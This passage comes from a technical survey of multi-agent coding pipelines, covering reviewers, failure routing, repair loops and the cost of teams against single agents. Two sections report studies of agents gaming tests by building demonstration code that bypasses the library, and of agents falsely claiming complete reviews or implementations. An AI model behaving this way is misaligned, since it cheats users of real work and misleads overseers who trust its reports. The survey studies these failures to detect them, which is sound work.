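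Each version comes from a single run, and Rajasekaran judged them personally. The harness also had a planner, unlike the single agent, and cost over 20 times as much. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed, or what a single agent would have achieved with $200.

Rajasekaran then tried to make the harness cheaper. Cutting many parts at once made the results worse, and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so he removed one at a time. With Claude Opus 4.6, he dropped the sprints and moved the grading to the end. He kept the planner because without it the generator started coding straight away and built fewer features.

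The simpler harness built a browser-based music production program in about four hours for $124. The generator worked for more than two hours without sprints, and the evaluator still found important gaps. In the first round, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that instruments had no control panels. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music because Claude can't hear.

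### Reviewers that only read the change

Many teams use a simpler check, in which an agent reads the changed code and lists problems. Cognition runs such a reviewer on the code its agent Devin writes. Yan reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per change and that about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors or security holes. These are Cognition's figures for its own product, and they don't include the number of false alarms or missed bugs.

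Yan gives two reasons why a reviewer works best without the coding agent's conversation. Its shorter context avoids context rot, and because it sees only the code, it has to work out what the code does and may question something the coding agent accepted, such as a user's instruction to build an insecure feature. The coding agent keeps the full conversation and uses it to discard findings that contradict the user's wishes or go beyond the task. Without this filter, the two agents can keep finding and fixing new things indefinitely.

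A controlled experiment only partly supports the advice. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, including code and technical documents, and compared four kinds of review. The score was F1, which is high only if a reviewer finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms.

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Once, in the author's conversation | 27.1% |
| Twice, in the author's conversation | 21.7% |
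| By a worker that knows the context | 23.8% |
| Once, in a fresh conversation | 28.6% |

Reviewing in a fresh conversation was clearly better than reviewing a second time in the old one, but its lead over a single review in the old conversation was small enough to be chance. All four scores are low, so a reviewer in a fresh conversation is still far from reliable enough to decide whether work passes.

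A fresh conversation also can't remove mistakes that come from the model itself. If a model has learned the wrong rule that every year divisible by four is a leap year, a second copy will approve code that treats 2100 as one. Yan is not very worried about such shared errors, arguing that training is now of high quality. However, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common. Using a model from another company therefore removes only some of the shared mistakes. But two reviews by the same model shared only about 52% of their findings, so a repeat review can still find something new.

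*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested how the choice of reviewer changes the result, using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as both writers and reviewers. It counted how many drafts went from failing the tests to passing them after review, and how many went from passing to failing.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | +21 |
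| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | −10 |

Opus 4.7 was the stronger writer here. GPT-5.5 improved with either reviewer, and reviewing its own work brought most of the benefit. GPT-5.5's reviews of Opus 4.7 did more harm than good. The reviewer's strength relative to the writer seems to have mattered more than whether they were different models.

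Reviewers break good code partly because they are too quick to criticize it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models tend to find fault with correct code and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. A pipeline should therefore rerun the tests after any change that follows a review and be able to restore the earlier version.

Splitting the review among specialists may not help either. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared single agents that cover every quality, such as security and performance, with systems that assign each quality to a separate agent. The single agents did about as well or better. The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and AI judges scored most of the results, so this is weak evidence about current models.

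### Passing the tests without delivering the work

A strong test suite can also distort what an agent builds. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a web table component, written for the React framework, as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. Because a library does nothing visible on its own, the 222 browser tests ran against a small demonstration application that was supposed to use it.

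In six runs, the agents had no access to these tests. In the other twelve, they could run the tests at any time and see which failed, but they could not see the test code. The researchers then inspected four parts of each library, such as sorting and row selection, to check whether the demonstration used them.

| Agent | Tests passed without access | Tests passed with access | Runs with access in which the demonstration bypassed part of the library |
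|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 165 to 189 | 222 in all six runs | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 148 to 173 | 221 or 222 in five runs, 161 in one | 5 of 6 |

Without access, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. They wrote their own small unit tests, which couldn't show how the table responded to clicks. With access, they passed at least 221 of the 222 tests in 11 of the 12 runs, but in seven runs the demonstration contained its own copy of the tested behavior, and the matching part of the library was unused or missing. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, but the agent reported that it had implemented the component.

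A correct library would have passed all 222 tests, so the agents were not exploiting a faulty test. The task also explicitly asked for reusable parts, and in half of the runs with access to the tests, the instructions described them as a development aid and not the goal. GPT-5.5 still bypassed the library in both runs where it received this warning and used the tests. In its third run with the warning, it never ran the tests and built a genuine library that passed 161 of them.

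The study covers one task and 18 runs, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Ma and colleagues also replaced part of the library with code that does nothing and reran the tests. In one run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, so the library could not have been doing the resizing. In another, the same change broke 12 of the 29. A pipeline could run this check on each worker's module, or have a fresh agent write a tiny program that uses only the delivered library.

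### Reports of checks that never happened

A reviewer agent's report may give a wrong account of the agent's own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. Each model's context window was large enough to hold all the files.

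In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, although reading a single line was enough for a file to count as read. Of these incomplete reviews, about 53% claimed to be complete and another 27% didn't mention the unread files, so 80.4% were misleading. This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and more capable models in a family were no more honest. The researchers designed the jobs to demand thorough reading, so the rates may be lower in everyday work.

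These false reports hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects, while those that wrongly claimed to have done so missed 58%. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but anyone reading their reports would have known to look again.

In a separate experiment, six models either had to delegate to workers or were not allowed to. Delegation increased the share of runs that covered every file but did not improve the reporting. When a review with workers was still incomplete, the report failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. An orchestrator therefore can't treat a worker's "reviewed, no problems found" as evidence that the worker looked at the files.

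The harness can supply better evidence, because it already logs every file an agent opens and every command it runs. It could attach a list of unread files to each review and reject any claim of a passing test that doesn't appear in the log. The list could still understate how much the agent skipped, since in 18% of the runs in which the agent opened every file, it covered less than half of the lines.

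## Sending a failure back to the agent that can fix it

When a check fails, the module where the fault shows up is often not the one that caused it. Feedback routing is the rule a pipeline uses to choose which agent to send a failed check to, and with what information. A wrong choice can do more harm than a wasted attempt, because an agent that gets a report about another agent's mistake will usually change something anyway.

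### One failed test, four possible faults

Suppose one worker writes the storage module of a small database library, and another writes the query module that searches the records. After the merge, a test stores three people aged 9, 25 and 40 and asks for everyone over 30. The program should return only the 40-year-old, but it also returns the 9-year-old because it compares the ages as text, and "9" comes after "30" in text order. The fault could be in any of four places.

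| Fault | What happened | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The plan called for numbers, but the storage worker saved text | The storage worker |
| Plan | The orchestrator told the storage worker to save text and the query worker to expect numbers | The orchestrator |
| Merge | The storage worker saved numbers, but an agent resolving a Git conflict kept an older version | The agent that merged |
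| Test | Under the specification, columns hold text unless the user declares them numeric, and the test declared nothing | Whoever is responsible for the tests |

In all four cases the wrong answer comes out of the query module, so a pipeline that routes failures by where they appear would send the report to the query worker. That worker would probably convert every value to a number before comparing, and the test would pass. But the storage module would still save values as text, so sorting by age would put 9 after 40, and the conversion would turn the postcode 02139 into 2139. If the test was wrong, the query worker would have broken correct code to make it pass.

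When the fault is in the storage code, the storage worker can fix it in one line, which also fixes sorting. But the worker may have followed a faulty plan, and then changing the format on its own could break any other module that relies on the same instructions. So the orchestrator has to choose one format and tell every worker that uses it.

A harness can narrow down the cause of a failure with a quick check: it stores the number 9 and reads it back, both in the merged program and on the storage worker's branch. If only the branch returns a number, the merge is at fault. If both return text instead of a number, the orchestrator's written assignments show whether the worker or the plan was wrong. Only the specification or a reference program can show that the test is wrong.

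### What a useful report contains

The query example suggests what the repairing agent needs:

- the exact command and the smallest input that fails
- the expected output, and whether it comes from the specification, a reference program or a test
- the actual output, including the full error message or the path to it
- the last version that passed, and what has changed since
- the suspected cause, marked as a guess
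- any repairs already tried, with their results

*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes a system for building web applications in which a testing agent clicks through the site. When a test fails, the system automatically turns the record of that test into a short report. For a failed login test, the report lists the steps completed (opening the page and filling in the email and password), the point of failure (no submit button) and what the page did contain. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a similar system, scripts read values from the running page, so the coding agent learns, for example, that a layout setting is "wrap" and should be "wrap-reverse", not just that the page looks wrong.

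An accurate summary of a failure can still omit the detail an agent needs to fix it. "The age filter returns the wrong people" correctly describes the database library's failure, but without the 9 in the output, an agent might look for a mistake in the comparison sign. A bare pass-or-fail signal omits even more, and models given only that signal in Cuadron and Gupta's repair experiment left many failures unfixed. By contrast, Fu and colleagues point out that a crash found by a fuzzer, which feeds random inputs to the software, comes with an input that reproduces it.

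The diagnoses in *WatchPoint* clearly helped weak coding models, but they could distract models strong enough to correct their own mistakes using only the test errors. A pipeline can therefore send a strong agent the raw evidence first and add a diagnosis only if the repair fails.

One cause can also produce many failures, as when a wrong argument in a solar run made 34 hidden tests fail. Reporting each failure separately could set several agents to work on the same bug. *AppLooper* (2026), a system for building applications, groups issues that concern the same part of the interface or have similar suspected causes, and retests them together. It handles complaints from the application's owner separately, checking them against the requirements the owner has confirmed and then passing them on in the owner's own words.

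### Where pipelines send failures

| Recipient | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The author of the code | Knows why the code looks as it does | Repeats its own misunderstanding |
| A dedicated debugger | Concentrates on the error | Lacks the reasons behind the code |
| The planner or orchestrator | Can change assignments and interfaces | Spends time on ordinary coding slips |
| A fresh agent | Has no attachment to earlier attempts | Has to relearn the code |

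Google's system for moving machine-learning models from the TensorFlow software framework to JAX returns failures to the agent that wrote the code. In Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026), *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration*, a planner writes steps, each with a completion condition, and an orchestrator gives them to one coder at a time. The coder builds and tests its work and repairs any failures itself. A failure reaches the orchestrator only if the coder can't produce code that builds, and the orchestrator then retries, skips the step or aborts. Nikolov and colleagues kept testing and repair with the coder so that it would have access to the whole history of the implementation.

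They tested the system on six YouTube models using Gemini 3 Pro, with more than ten runs of each setup per model. An AI judge counted how many items on a checklist the new code contained. The full system averaged 78%, while single agents averaged 36% to 40% but took only a fifth to a third as long. The gain is weak evidence about the effect of routing, because the checklist measures completeness more than correctness and the multi-agent setups also had a planner and an orchestrator. The study still shows that author repair can work in a large production codebase.

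In AgentForge, Kumar and colleagues give a dedicated debugging agent the code and the full error output when a test fails, and let it try up to three times to fix the problem. With GPT-4o, the pipeline fixed 40% of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 14% for a single model call that couldn't run anything. On the first 100 issues, removing the debugger lowered the number fixed from 42 to 31. But the version without a debugger had no repair loop at all, so this comparison shows that repair helps without testing whether a separate agent should do it.

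The failures in AgentForge also show the limits of this route. Of the 30 failed tasks Kumar and colleagues examined, 12 had the wrong file or line, often because the planner had found the main file but missed others that also needed changes. The debugger didn't receive the plan, which made these errors hard for it to correct. Some of the other failures came from brittle tests the tester wrote, which a debugger could pass without fixing the bug.

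*Context Engineering for Multi-Agent LLM Code Assistants* (Haseeb, 2025) describes a Claude Code setup in which the orchestrator passed the error output to either the responsible agent or a debugging agent. The evaluation consists of case studies on one web application, so it can't show which route worked better.

### When the fault is in the plan

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measures how often later agents correct earlier ones. A planner, an executor and a critic answered multiple-choice questions in turn, each seeing the previous answers, and Barrak compared every answer with the correct one. Depending on the model and role, a later agent corrected a mistake on 1% to 10% of questions and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 0.25% to 1.9%. Most errors in the final answers started with the planner. As planner, GPT-4o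 made mistakes on 40% of exam questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 7%.

The experiment exaggerates the planner's share of the blame. The "plan" was itself an answer to the question, and when all three agents were wrong, the scoring blamed the planner, even if the executor would have failed without the planner's influence. Assigning blame also required the right answer, which a working pipeline usually doesn't have. Still, the design never sent a mistake back to the planner, and the later agents repaired only some of the planner's errors.

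A pipeline needs a way to decide which failures to send to the planner, since sending all of them would be wasteful. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases the decision on whether the failing step had the inputs it needed. In its example, agents plan a trip for five people with a budget of $3,000. If the agent that researches hotels returns a response that breaks off halfway, its inputs were fine, so it tries again. If the finished plan costs $3,600, with $2,880 for hotels and $720 for transport, assembling it again can't help, because none of the hotels found so far fits the $2,280 left after transport. The system then adds a new search for cheaper hotels and keeps the route and the transport.

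Sun and colleagues tested this on 30 applications and 9,000 tasks of many kinds, not only software. The applications got 58.0% of the tasks right without repair and 84.8% with it, using about 18% more tokens. Reflexion, a method in which agents criticize their own attempts and retry, reached 63.5% and used more tokens than Dittany. Combining the two kinds of repair used fewer tokens and was more accurate than always revising the plan. For the database library, the same rule would have the storage worker try again if its instructions were enough to produce the right format, and have the orchestrator revise the instructions if they were not.

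### How well an AI can find the agent at fault

Failure attribution is the task of finding the agent and the step that caused a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause by imagining a correction. Let *Z* be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive if

*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with that step corrected) = 0

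where the later steps change to follow from the correction. If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause. This definition suits repair, because it picks out the step where a change would have saved the run. But the people who labelled the data had to judge what would have happened, since they couldn't rerun it.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling which agent and step caused each failure in 184 failed runs, mostly of agents answering research questions. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole record at once. It found the right step more often when it read one step at a time, but only 14.2% of the time. In records of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell to almost zero.

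Later methods and models have done better. *TrajAudit* (Wang, 2026) used the report of the failed tests to direct an investigating agent to the part of a coding run where the error probably lies. On 102 failures of coding agents, it was better than the best earlier method at finding the exact step, by 10.8% when a reference was available and 21.6% when it wasn't. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur in the record. It then gives the model the details of the steps it traced and an outline of the rest.

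| Method and model | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, GPT-4o | 184, mostly short | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The same 184 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | 1,140, averaging 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Part of the improvement on the short runs came from the model. Sonnet 5.5 named the right agent 65.8% of the time and the right step 28.3% of the time just by reading the whole record at once.

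The longer runs in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) are closer to a long software task. The decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end. The paper's method, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the right agent in 51.1% of runs and the exact step in 24.1%, about the same as Luo and colleagues' method. Both results come from small, cheap models, so a frontier model might do better.

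Human labels also limit these tests. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs made by inserting errors into successful runs, one per run, and keeping only those that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, though inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make by themselves.

A pipeline that relied on these methods alone would send about half its failures on long runs to the wrong agent. Finding the cause doesn't guarantee a repair either, and Luo and colleagues note that they haven't tested whether a run succeeds once the steps their method identifies are corrected. Running the modules separately, as in the database example, is a better first test, and a model's guess is most useful when such tests are inconclusive. Attribution is more dependable over many runs. In one system that Zhang, Yin and colleagues examined, all three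 methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, which is enough for a developer to see which agent's instructions need work.

### Repair loops that don't end

A repair loop can keep running until the money runs out. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a design guide without experiments of its own, recommends a spending limit, a test for lack of progress, and a list of named ways for the loop to end, none of which counts an error as success. A loop might end because the checks pass, repairs have stopped making progress, the budget has run out, or a person has to decide something.

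Many systems limit repairs only by counting attempts. According to Fu and colleagues, AgentCoder stops when all its tests pass or after five rounds. AgentForge allows three repairs, and Kumar and colleagues found little gain after the second. A count alone doesn't distinguish an agent that is fixing one test after another from one that is stuck. In 6 of the 30 failed AgentForge tasks, the debugger repeated failing attempts, and the error output hardly changed between them. A harness can detect this by comparing the outputs. If the same test fails with the same message after a repair, the harness can pass the report to another agent before reaching the limit, since an agent that retries tends to repeat its mistake.

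*The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) found that a model's repairs quickly became less effective with each attempt. It proposes clearing the conversation at a point calculated for each model and starting again from the original problem, while keeping the total at six attempts. As with any handoff, the fresh agent should also get the failing input and the results of earlier repairs.

Loops between an author and a reviewer can continue even when nothing is wrong, because a reviewer can nearly always find something to criticize. Yan reports that Cognition's reviewer often finds new bugs in each of several rounds, which takes time. *Adversarial Review* (2026) ends the loop only if the reviewer finds no flaw on its first pass and a second agent, the critic, agrees immediately. If the reviewer raised a false alarm on 60% of correct versions and the critic always let it stand, correct code would go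 through 2.5 reviews on average, and about one time in 13 it would still be in the loop after five. Each extra round also gives the author a chance to break the code.

Cognition's filter, in which the author discards findings that go against the user's request, limits such loops. But if the user has asked for something insecure, the author may discard findings about the security problem. Sending those findings to the user would be safer.

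Some agents also keep checking after the work is done. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) asked bug-fixing agents, when their own tests first passed, whether they would submit. The agents agreed in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although 61% to 72% of those that carried on already had a fix that passed the hidden tests. In one harness, SWE-agent, stopping when a fresh AI judge approved the work cut costs by 32.5% and lowered the share of bugs fixed by 2.3 points. A rule that only counted passing tests cut costs by 54.2% and lowered the share by 2.8 points. Such a rule would be dangerous on a ProgramBench task, where Lyu and colleagues found that agents stopped after a passing check while many hidden tests still failed.

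### Workers that report problems early

So far, a failure has reached the orchestrator only after a worker finished or a check failed. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a worker pause at any step and send the orchestrator a message describing its progress, what is blocking it and the change it wants, along with the tool outputs that support the request. The orchestrator can change the worker's goal, information, tools or budget, or stop the worker. Unless stopped, the worker then continues in the same conversation.

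Feng and colleagues calculate that an orchestrator that waits for workers to finish will often respond to problems too late. Suppose a worker runs for *H* steps, something goes wrong at a random point, and the orchestrator has to respond within *δ* steps to save the work. If it can respond only when the worker finishes, it is in time only if the problem arose in the last *δ* steps, which has a probability of *δ*/*H*. With 40 steps and a window of 5, that is 12.5%.

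In one test, the researchers took tools away from workers in the middle of a job. With early reports, 92% of the workers recovered, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. On GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant tasks with changing circumstances, the system solved 55.5% of the tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash workers, compared with 44.5% for the best alternative, a single agent. Having the orchestrator check on workers at fixed intervals also helped them adapt to changes, but frequent checks interrupted their work and lowered the overall success rate.

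On SWE-bench Verified, however, the system beat the best alternative by only one percentage point with each of three models. A bug report doesn't change while an agent works on it, so the system has less to adapt to. Building a whole program may offer more opportunities to adapt. For example, the worker that wrote Lua's coroutine library could have asked for access to the call stack as soon as it needed it.

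Early reports help only if the orchestrator acts on them. Kimi Code's main agent, for example, failed to act when a worker reported missing classes. Feng and colleagues also used workers' requests to train a small orchestrator, Qwen3.5-9B. A model judged whether each request resulted from a mistake in the original assignment, such as an ambiguous goal, or from a change that nobody could have foreseen, and they trained only on the requests caused by mistakes. Training on these requests and on rewards for finished tasks raised the orchestrator's success on GAIA2 from 43.8% to 49.2%.

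## Teams compared with single agents at equal time and cost

Planners, reviewers and repair loops all cost money, and a single agent with the same budget might do as well. A team is worth using only if it does better than a single agent would in the same time or for the same price. CAID, for example, beat a single agent in all six of its comparisons but cost 1.7 to 4.3 times as much. Lyu and colleagues point out that Anthropic found token use alone explained 80% of the variation in the performance of its multi-agent research system.

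### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In a fair comparison, the team and the single agent use the same model, tools, instructions and environment. They also get the same time or money, or the researchers record how each one's score rises as it spends more. Final scores alone are not enough, because a team that finishes two points ahead after spending three times as much may have been behind at every smaller budget.

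An equal-cost comparison has to specify which tokens count. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) gave both sides the same number of written tokens, including hidden reasoning. Each agent in a team has to read its own copy of the instructions, so an equal total would mostly penalize the team for duplicated prompts. But users also pay for reading, and in the paper's pilot a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. At the list prices that Lyu and colleagues give for GPT-5.6 Sol, writing a million tokens costs $20 and rereading 57 million from the cache costs $22.80, so a comparison that counts only written tokens can leave out more than half the bill.

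Averages per agent can also mislead, because the user pays for total tokens. In the web-development teams studied in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and then rose again, while total tokens kept rising.

A fixed budget also shrinks each agent's share. *PACE* (2026) gives the tokens left for reasoning in each call as

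*b* = max(0, (*B* − Σ *C*ₖ) / (*K* *T*))

where *B* is the budget, *K* the number of agents, *T* the number of rounds in which they communicate, and *C*ₖ what agent *k* spends on standing instructions and repeated messages. Suppose the budget is 100,000 tokens and each agent's overhead is 5,000. A single agent has 95,000 tokens for one continuous line of reasoning. Five agents that communicate for three rounds have 5,000 per call. Together they still have 75,000 tokens, but no agent can think for long about any one problem.

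### Why one agent should win at equal thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that agents in a team pass on after reading *C*. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that

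*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing tells you about another. The messages come from *C*, so they can't tell you more about the answer than *C* does. Anyone who can answer correctly from the messages could do at least as well from *C*, by writing the same messages and then reasoning in the same way.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. If a long or cluttered conversation causes it to miss relevant facts, a team that filters the material well can match or outperform it.

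Tran and Kiela compared single agents with five kinds of team, using four models, on questions that require combining several facts. In each comparison, every system had the same budget of thinking tokens, which exclude prompts and final answers. The single agent scored best or statistically tied for best at every budget except 100 tokens, which was too few for any system to reason usefully. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0% correct, compared with 38.0% for agents that debated and 37.6% for agents that worked in sequence.

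They also found that a single agent and a team with equal budgets could produce different amounts of visible reasoning. When a single Gemini 2.5 agent had a large budget, its visible reasoning stopped well short of the limit. A team made several calls and so produced more visible reasoning under the same limit. Some apparent gains from teamwork may come from this extra reasoning.

The theory fits coding less well. A worker that runs the reference program on a new input gets output that was never in the orchestrator's context, so its report can add information. But a single agent could run the same command. In practice, the comparison depends on whether a single agent does enough of this work before it stops, and on how much more a team costs.

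### Thirty random tasks from each of two benchmarks

Lyu and colleagues tested Codex's built-in workers on tasks that require building a whole program or library. They drew 30 tasks at random from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo, with ten from each difficulty level. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent either worked alone or received one extra sentence allowing it to delegate to up to 20 workers "when useful". Each run ended when the agent declared the task complete or after four hours. The researchers saved the program every five minutes and scored each copy to plot score against time and against cost.

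The main agent delegated in every run that allowed it, usually to 7 to 10 workers. The researchers repeated the ProgramBench comparison with two later models. They priced all three models at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, so differences in the costs below reflect differences in token use.

| Benchmark and model | Score, one agent | Score, team | Minutes, one agent | Minutes, team | Cost, one agent | Cost, team |
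|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 27 | 19 | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 39 | 40 | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 18 | 24 | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 61 | 52 | $5.50 | $14.30 |

The team scored higher than the single agent in all four rows, by 1.2 to 4.7 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. More than half of the largest gain, which was with GPT-6.1 Sol, came from one task, hush. The single agent passed 13.0% of the tests on that task and the team passed 87.7%, which added 2.5 points to the average over 30 tasks. The median gain with that model was 1.5 points.

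Chance could explain the team's gains of 1.2 and 1.5 points. Two GPT-5.6 Sol runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, and repeating the comparison reversed which side was ahead on 10 of the 30 tasks. If this noise is normally distributed and each side gets one run per task, the average gain over 30 tasks has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is larger than either gain. A small real gain is still likely, because the team was ahead with every model and on both benchmarks.

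The sample also overrepresents tasks rated hard, which make up a third of it but only 18 of the 200 tasks in the ProgramBench release that Lyu and colleagues used. With each of the three models, the median gain on easy and medium tasks was between 0.6 and 1.7 points, so the gain over the whole benchmark would probably be smaller than the table suggests.

At equal time, the team had a clear advantage only on NL2Repo. After five minutes it had passed 47.2% of the tests, compared with 16.9% for the single agent. It finished about seven minutes sooner and cost $8.54 more, or roughly $70 for each hour saved. NL2Repo's hidden tests check modules separately, so each worker's module can start passing tests as soon as it is written. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none can pass until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. The team's main agent wrote that file after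 a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for the single agent.

At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the team on both benchmarks. At $3 per NL2Repo task, the single agent scored 67.1% and the team 31.5%. On ProgramBench, the single agent scored 67.6%, while the team scored zero because it hadn't yet joined its modules into a working program. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the team, because the researchers took its scores from runs that were meant to continue, and no agent knew about a $3 limit. An orchestrator that knew about the limit might have started two workers instead of ten and connected their code sooner.

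The comparison is also unfair to the single agent at larger budgets. The team took the lead only after spending about four times the single agent's average cost, and by then the single agent had usually stopped. The curve keeps the single agent's score flat after it stops, although a user could have spent the remaining budget asking it to continue.

When Lyu and colleagues let a Sol agent delegate any part of the job to cheaper Luna workers, the team scored 2.4 points below the single agent on NL2Repo and 2.2 below it on ProgramBench, and cost more on both. Luna workers did raise the score in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, where the orchestrator's instructions limited them to planning.

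### Hard tasks and newer models

Teams had a larger advantage over single agents on hard ProgramBench tasks. On the 16 hard tasks that Lyu and colleagues also used to test the probe sentence, the team's average advantage fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. They attribute much of the decline to single agents checking their own work for longer.

The team's advantage shrank with newer models partly because single agents left fewer failures to fix. A single GPT-6.1 Sol agent passed 73.5% of the tests on these tasks, compared with 56.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As a share of the tests the single agent failed, the team's net gain was about 20% with GPT-5.6 Sol, 13% with GPT-6 Sol and 11% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of the fall on this measure came between the first two models.

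The trend is also less certain than the averages suggest. On the same 16 tasks, the median gain rose from 4.9 to 6.7 points, then fell to 3.1. On the ten hard tasks in the random sample, the median gain moved in the opposite direction, rising from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points over the same three models. Lyu and colleagues don't reconcile the two results. Repeated runs differ by about 7 points, and with so few tasks, a few unusual runs could produce either pattern. The data do support the weaker conclusion that a gain measured with one model may not hold for the next.

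A team's advantage might also take hours to appear. In the extended runs, the team was ahead at equal time once its program built. At equal cost, the single agent led early and the team passed it late on two of the three tasks, though its lead was clear only on delta. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team took less than half as long to reach that point. But an extended team run with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $500 on average, while a run that ended when the agent chose to stop cost less than $20.

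### The same test in Claude Code

Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison in Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 to test whether these results depend on OpenAI's models and harness. They ran each setup once on ten random tasks from each benchmark. On ProgramBench, the team averaged 95.5% and the single agent 90.7%, but the team cost 3.1 times as much.

The gain came entirely from a few of the ten tasks. On four tasks, the main agent started between 4 and 13 workers. The team finished 12.6 to 18.6 points ahead on three of these, and both the team and the single agent scored above 99% on the fourth. On the other six tasks, the main agent started at most two workers, and the scores were within 2 points of each other. Opus 5.5 seems to have judged quite well when to delegate. Two other models in Claude Code, Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3, were also allowed to delegate but never did so on delta or solar,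 where Opus's team did much better than Opus alone.

On NL2Repo, the main agent delegated every time, but the team averaged 90.5% and the single agent 94.4%. Most of the difference came from one task, where the team left out helper code that the tests import. On the other nine tasks, the two averages were within half a point of each other. Parallel work didn't help there because the single agent was already close to the maximum score.

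Lyu and colleagues also ran six pairs on delta and solar in which the team had two hours and the single agent had four. The team led at the two-hour mark in every pair. After four hours, the single agent had nearly caught up on delta (66.5% against the team's 70.5%) and was slightly ahead on solar (71.4% against 69.6%). Both gaps are within the variation between runs. On these tasks, parallel work mainly reduced waiting time.

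### Three products on 354 tasks

Li and colleagues ran a broader comparison with tighter time limits. They tested each product on its own company's model (GPT-5.4 for Codex, Opus 5 for Claude Code, K3 for Kimi Code) with its workers switched on and off, keeping the model, prompt, environment and time limit the same. The 354 tasks include RepoZero, in which the agent rebuilds Python packages in JavaScript or rebuilds C code in Rust. They ran each product once per task in each mode, for a total of 2,124 runs costing $20,780.

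The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, first without workers and then with them. The last three rows combine the results for all five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | 71.0 → 71.0 | 83.0 → 59.0 | 77.0 → 59.0 |
| RepoZero (150) | 40.0 → 40.7 | 42.7 → 26.7 | 37.3 → 38.7 |
| NL2Repo (26) | 34.6 → 57.7 | 57.7 → 65.4 | 57.7 → 46.2 |
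| ProgramBench (50) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| LoopsBench (28) | 21.4 → 25.0 | 7.1 → 21.4 | 25.0 → 25.0 |
| All tasks solved | 41.2 → 43.5 | 46.3 → 34.5 | 43.8 → 38.4 |
| Average minutes per task | 9.3 → 10.2 | 31.1 → 40.1 | 21.7 → 23.5 |
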